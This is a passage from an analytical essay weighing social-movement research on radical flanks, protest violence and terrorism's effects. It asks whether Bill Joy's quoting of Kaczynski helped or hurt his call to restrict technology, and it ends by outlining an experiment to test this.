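The radical group's aims, by contrast, had no clear effect on support for the peaceful group. This suggests that Kaczynski's bombs would affect readers' opinion of Joy more than his wish to abolish industry would. But Kaczynski was radical in both ways, and radical methods may help the peaceful group less when the radicals' aim is also radical. In the animal rights experiment, radical methods raised support for the peaceful group by 0.42 points when the radicals' aim was moderate, but by only 0.05 when it was radical. The climate experiment found a difference in the same direction. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both may be due to chance.

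Simpson and colleagues also asked participants about the cause itself, including whether they planned to eat less meat or supported climate policies. Radical methods made no detectable difference to the answers. This result is relevant to Joy because he was asking readers to accept a policy and had no organization for them to join.

Other researchers have found different results. A report from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. The movements they studied included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a more recent experiment in which extreme protests increased people's concern about climate change and their intention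 to act, even though participants supported the protesters less. Perhaps people who already worry about the climate can dislike a protest and still be reminded of the problem. Protests for a less familiar cause might not have this effect.

The benefit to moderates is also unreliable. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed fake newspaper articles to 485 people in a British experiment about university catering and 455 in an American one about fracking. The presence of radicals increased support for the moderates in the British experiment. In the American one, the main result was lower support for the radicals, and people who sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly to the methods.

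An earlier experiment by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), suggests that violence does less damage to a group that already has a bad reputation. They showed 800 people a scenario based on clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. Violence by the anti-racists made them seem less reasonable, which reduced support for them and in some cases helped the white nationalists. Violence by the white nationalists made little difference because, as Willer told Stanford News (2018), people already considered them extremely unreasonable. By 2000, Kaczynski already had a terrible reputation, but Joy was a respected engineer with a good deal to lose.

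These experiments mostly measure reactions to a short description of a protest, and none involves a serial killer. Participants in the 2022 experiments read about both groups within minutes, which Simpson and colleagues think may have strengthened the contrast. With a longer gap, people might have remembered only that animal rights activists do alarming things. Nobody tried to persuade participants that the two groups were the same, and the researchers warn that opponents who did this could cancel or even reverse the benefit to moderates.

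### Violence from inside and outside a movement

Outside the laboratory, Chenoweth and Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or create an independent state. Some had an armed wing that emerged from the movement, as the campaign against apartheid in South Africa did. Others took place while a separate armed group was fighting in the same country, as in the Philippines in the 1980s.

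| Violence during the campaign | Campaigns | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| From inside the movement | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Only from a separate group | 19 | 10 (53%) |
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |

The pattern suggests that violence hurts a campaign most when it comes from the campaign's own side. But the evidence is weak. The gap between campaigns with internal violence and those without it was significant only by a lenient standard, and it disappeared when Chenoweth and Schock controlled for factors such as the country's population and level of democracy. They also found no sign that violence helped.

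They found a clearer difference in participation. Campaigns with armed violence nearby had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without it, after adjusting for population. Larger campaigns were more likely to succeed, so violence might hurt a campaign by discouraging people from joining. The cause could also run the other way, since activists may take up arms because too few people are marching. Fear of being shot at a demonstration also would not affect whether readers agree with a magazine essay like Joy's.

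The distinction between insiders and outsiders matters for AI because people can disagree about whether an attacker is an insider. PauseAI said that Daniel Moreno-Gama, who allegedly firebombed Sam Altman's home, was never a member, but he had reportedly posted 34 messages on its Discord server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Critics of the group can emphasize those messages, while supporters point to his lack of membership.

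OpenAI's first public statement did not blame its critics. But the following week, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences" (Fortune, 2026). Lehane connected public warnings with violence, though he did not say in these remarks that PauseAI had caused the attack. Simpson and colleagues did not test this kind of pressure in their experiments.

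It is unclear how the attack changed public opinion. Transformer's writer thought that some ordinary opponents of AI had celebrated it while people who work on AI safety condemned it. But people who celebrate an attack online may have hated the company already, and their posts are weak evidence of how undecided people reacted. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examines the record of anti-AI violence and how new terrorist causes emerge, which is a different question from how violence affects support for peaceful critics.

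### Do extreme methods imply extreme aims?

The political scientist Max Abrahms argues that terrorism backfires because people infer what terrorists want from what they do, and pay little attention to what they say they want. If a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society, even if it has asked for something modest. Abrahms calls this the "Correspondence of Means and Ends bias." The idea draws on work by the psychologist Edward Jones, who found that people tend to infer someone's purpose from the consequences of their actions.

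Abrahms (2006) first applied the idea to 28 groups on the U.S. State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations. The groups had 42 policy goals between them and achieved three, or 7 percent. Groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none. He counted partial successes as successes and credited terrorism with all of them, which if anything made the groups look more successful than they were. But many of the groups wanted things that no government would grant, such as the destruction of Israel, and might have failed with any method.

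Abrahms later tested the inference directly on a national sample of American adults. Young describes the experiment in *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?*. Participants read about a group that had taken American hostages, wanted some of its members released from prison, and promised to lay down its weapons in return. In one version the hostages were unharmed, and in the other the group killed them. Participants who read about the killings were 20 percent more likely to rate the group's aims as the most extreme on a seven-point scale, and 23 percent more likely to think it would keep fighting after its demand was met.

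Abrahms concludes that violence makes a threat more believable and a promise less so. Young objects that this conclusion comes from a single experiment on Americans, who may have been thinking of the September 11 attacks. He also points out that many terrorist groups do have extreme aims, so the public is often right to assume they do.

Anyone who inferred from Kaczynski's bombs that he wanted to destroy industrial society would have been right too. Readers would be wrong only if they inferred that Joy wanted the same because he agreed with three paragraphs Kaczynski wrote. Abrahms did not test whether people make this mistake, because his participants judged only the hostage-takers.

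Kaczynski is also a partial exception to Abrahms's rule, because he demanded that a newspaper print his manifesto and succeeded. But he wanted publication as a step toward revolution, and he got no closer to revolution.

Terrorists also have trouble communicating their complaints. In Prosocial World's *Why Terrorists Are Misunderstood* (2023), Abrahms cites a study of two newspapers' coverage of 158 terrorist incidents. Less than 10 percent of the coverage dealt with the terrorists' grievances, even superficially. This is a problem for Kurzweil's idea that violence leads people to look for a legitimate complaint, since most readers never learn what the complaint is. Kaczynski avoided this problem by having his whole argument printed.

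### How much of this applies to Joy?

Joy's essay follows the same order as the 2022 experiments, in that readers meet an extremist near the beginning and a man with a milder proposal soon afterward. Treaties and inspections might well seem moderate after a reminder of the bombings, especially to readers who would otherwise find them drastic.

But in those experiments the peaceful group never mentioned the radical one. Joy introduced Kaczynski himself and said that he saw merit in his reasoning. This makes readers less likely to contrast the two men and more likely to associate them, although Joy also condemned the murders. Chenoweth and Schock cite Deana Rohlinger's study of the American anti-abortion movement, which describes a similar tension. Moderate organizations could benefit from other groups' extreme language, but once those groups used violence, the moderates had to distance themselves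 to avoid being harmed by it.

Kaczynski was not part of Joy's movement either. In 2000 there was hardly a movement for relinquishment, and Kaczynski shared one of Joy's premises but not his aims or methods. The bombings were also in the past and well known, so the quotation could remind readers of them and associate them with Joy, but could not shock anyone as a new attack would. The research on movements therefore offers only a rough guide to whether the quotation helped or hurt Joy.

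### An experiment with the passage

Joy's informal test on his friends had no comparison group that saw a different name. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to read one of several versions of the quotation, then have everyone read the same short statement of Joy's proposal.

| What participants read before the proposal | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Support for the proposal alone |
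| The passage, with no author | Whether the argument helps the proposal |
| The passage, by "a mathematician who once taught at Berkeley" | Whether a neutral author makes a difference |
| The passage, by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber | Whether his name helps or hurts |
| The passage, by Kaczynski, then a critic who ties Joy to him | Whether opponents can use the name against Joy |

The description of the mathematician is true of Kaczynski, so the researchers would not have to invent an author. The description might make the passage seem more expert, but the version with no author would help to reveal this effect. Every name would come after the passage, as in Wired, and Joy's condemnation of the killings would follow Kaczynski's name. Afterward the researchers would tell everyone who wrote the passage.

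Participants would rate how convincing the passage was and how reasonable Joy seemed, and say whether they supported specific limits on research. They would answer each question separately because the answers could move in different directions. If Molly is right, Kaczynski's name should make the passage less convincing and lower support for Joy's limits. If Kurzweil is right, the name should leave support for the limits unchanged or raise it. People might also think less of Joy for quoting a murderer without changing their views on research.

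The experiment would need about 800 people for each of its five versions, or about 4,000 in total. This assumes that the name changes support for the limits by 0.14 standard deviations, as radical methods did for the peaceful groups. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people each group needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference is about 16 divided by the square of that difference, and 16 / 0.14² is roughly 800. The researchers should also repeat the questions a week or two later, in case people forget the details of Joy's proposal and remember only the Unabomber.

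Some participants would recognize the passage even without Kaczynski's name, so the researchers would have to ask whether they had and analyze their answers separately. The results would also describe today's readers, who may differ from those of 2000. Many younger people know Kaczynski from jokes about "Uncle Ted" and do not remember the bombings, and someone who uses AI every day may find his account of dependence more convincing than a Wired subscriber did then.
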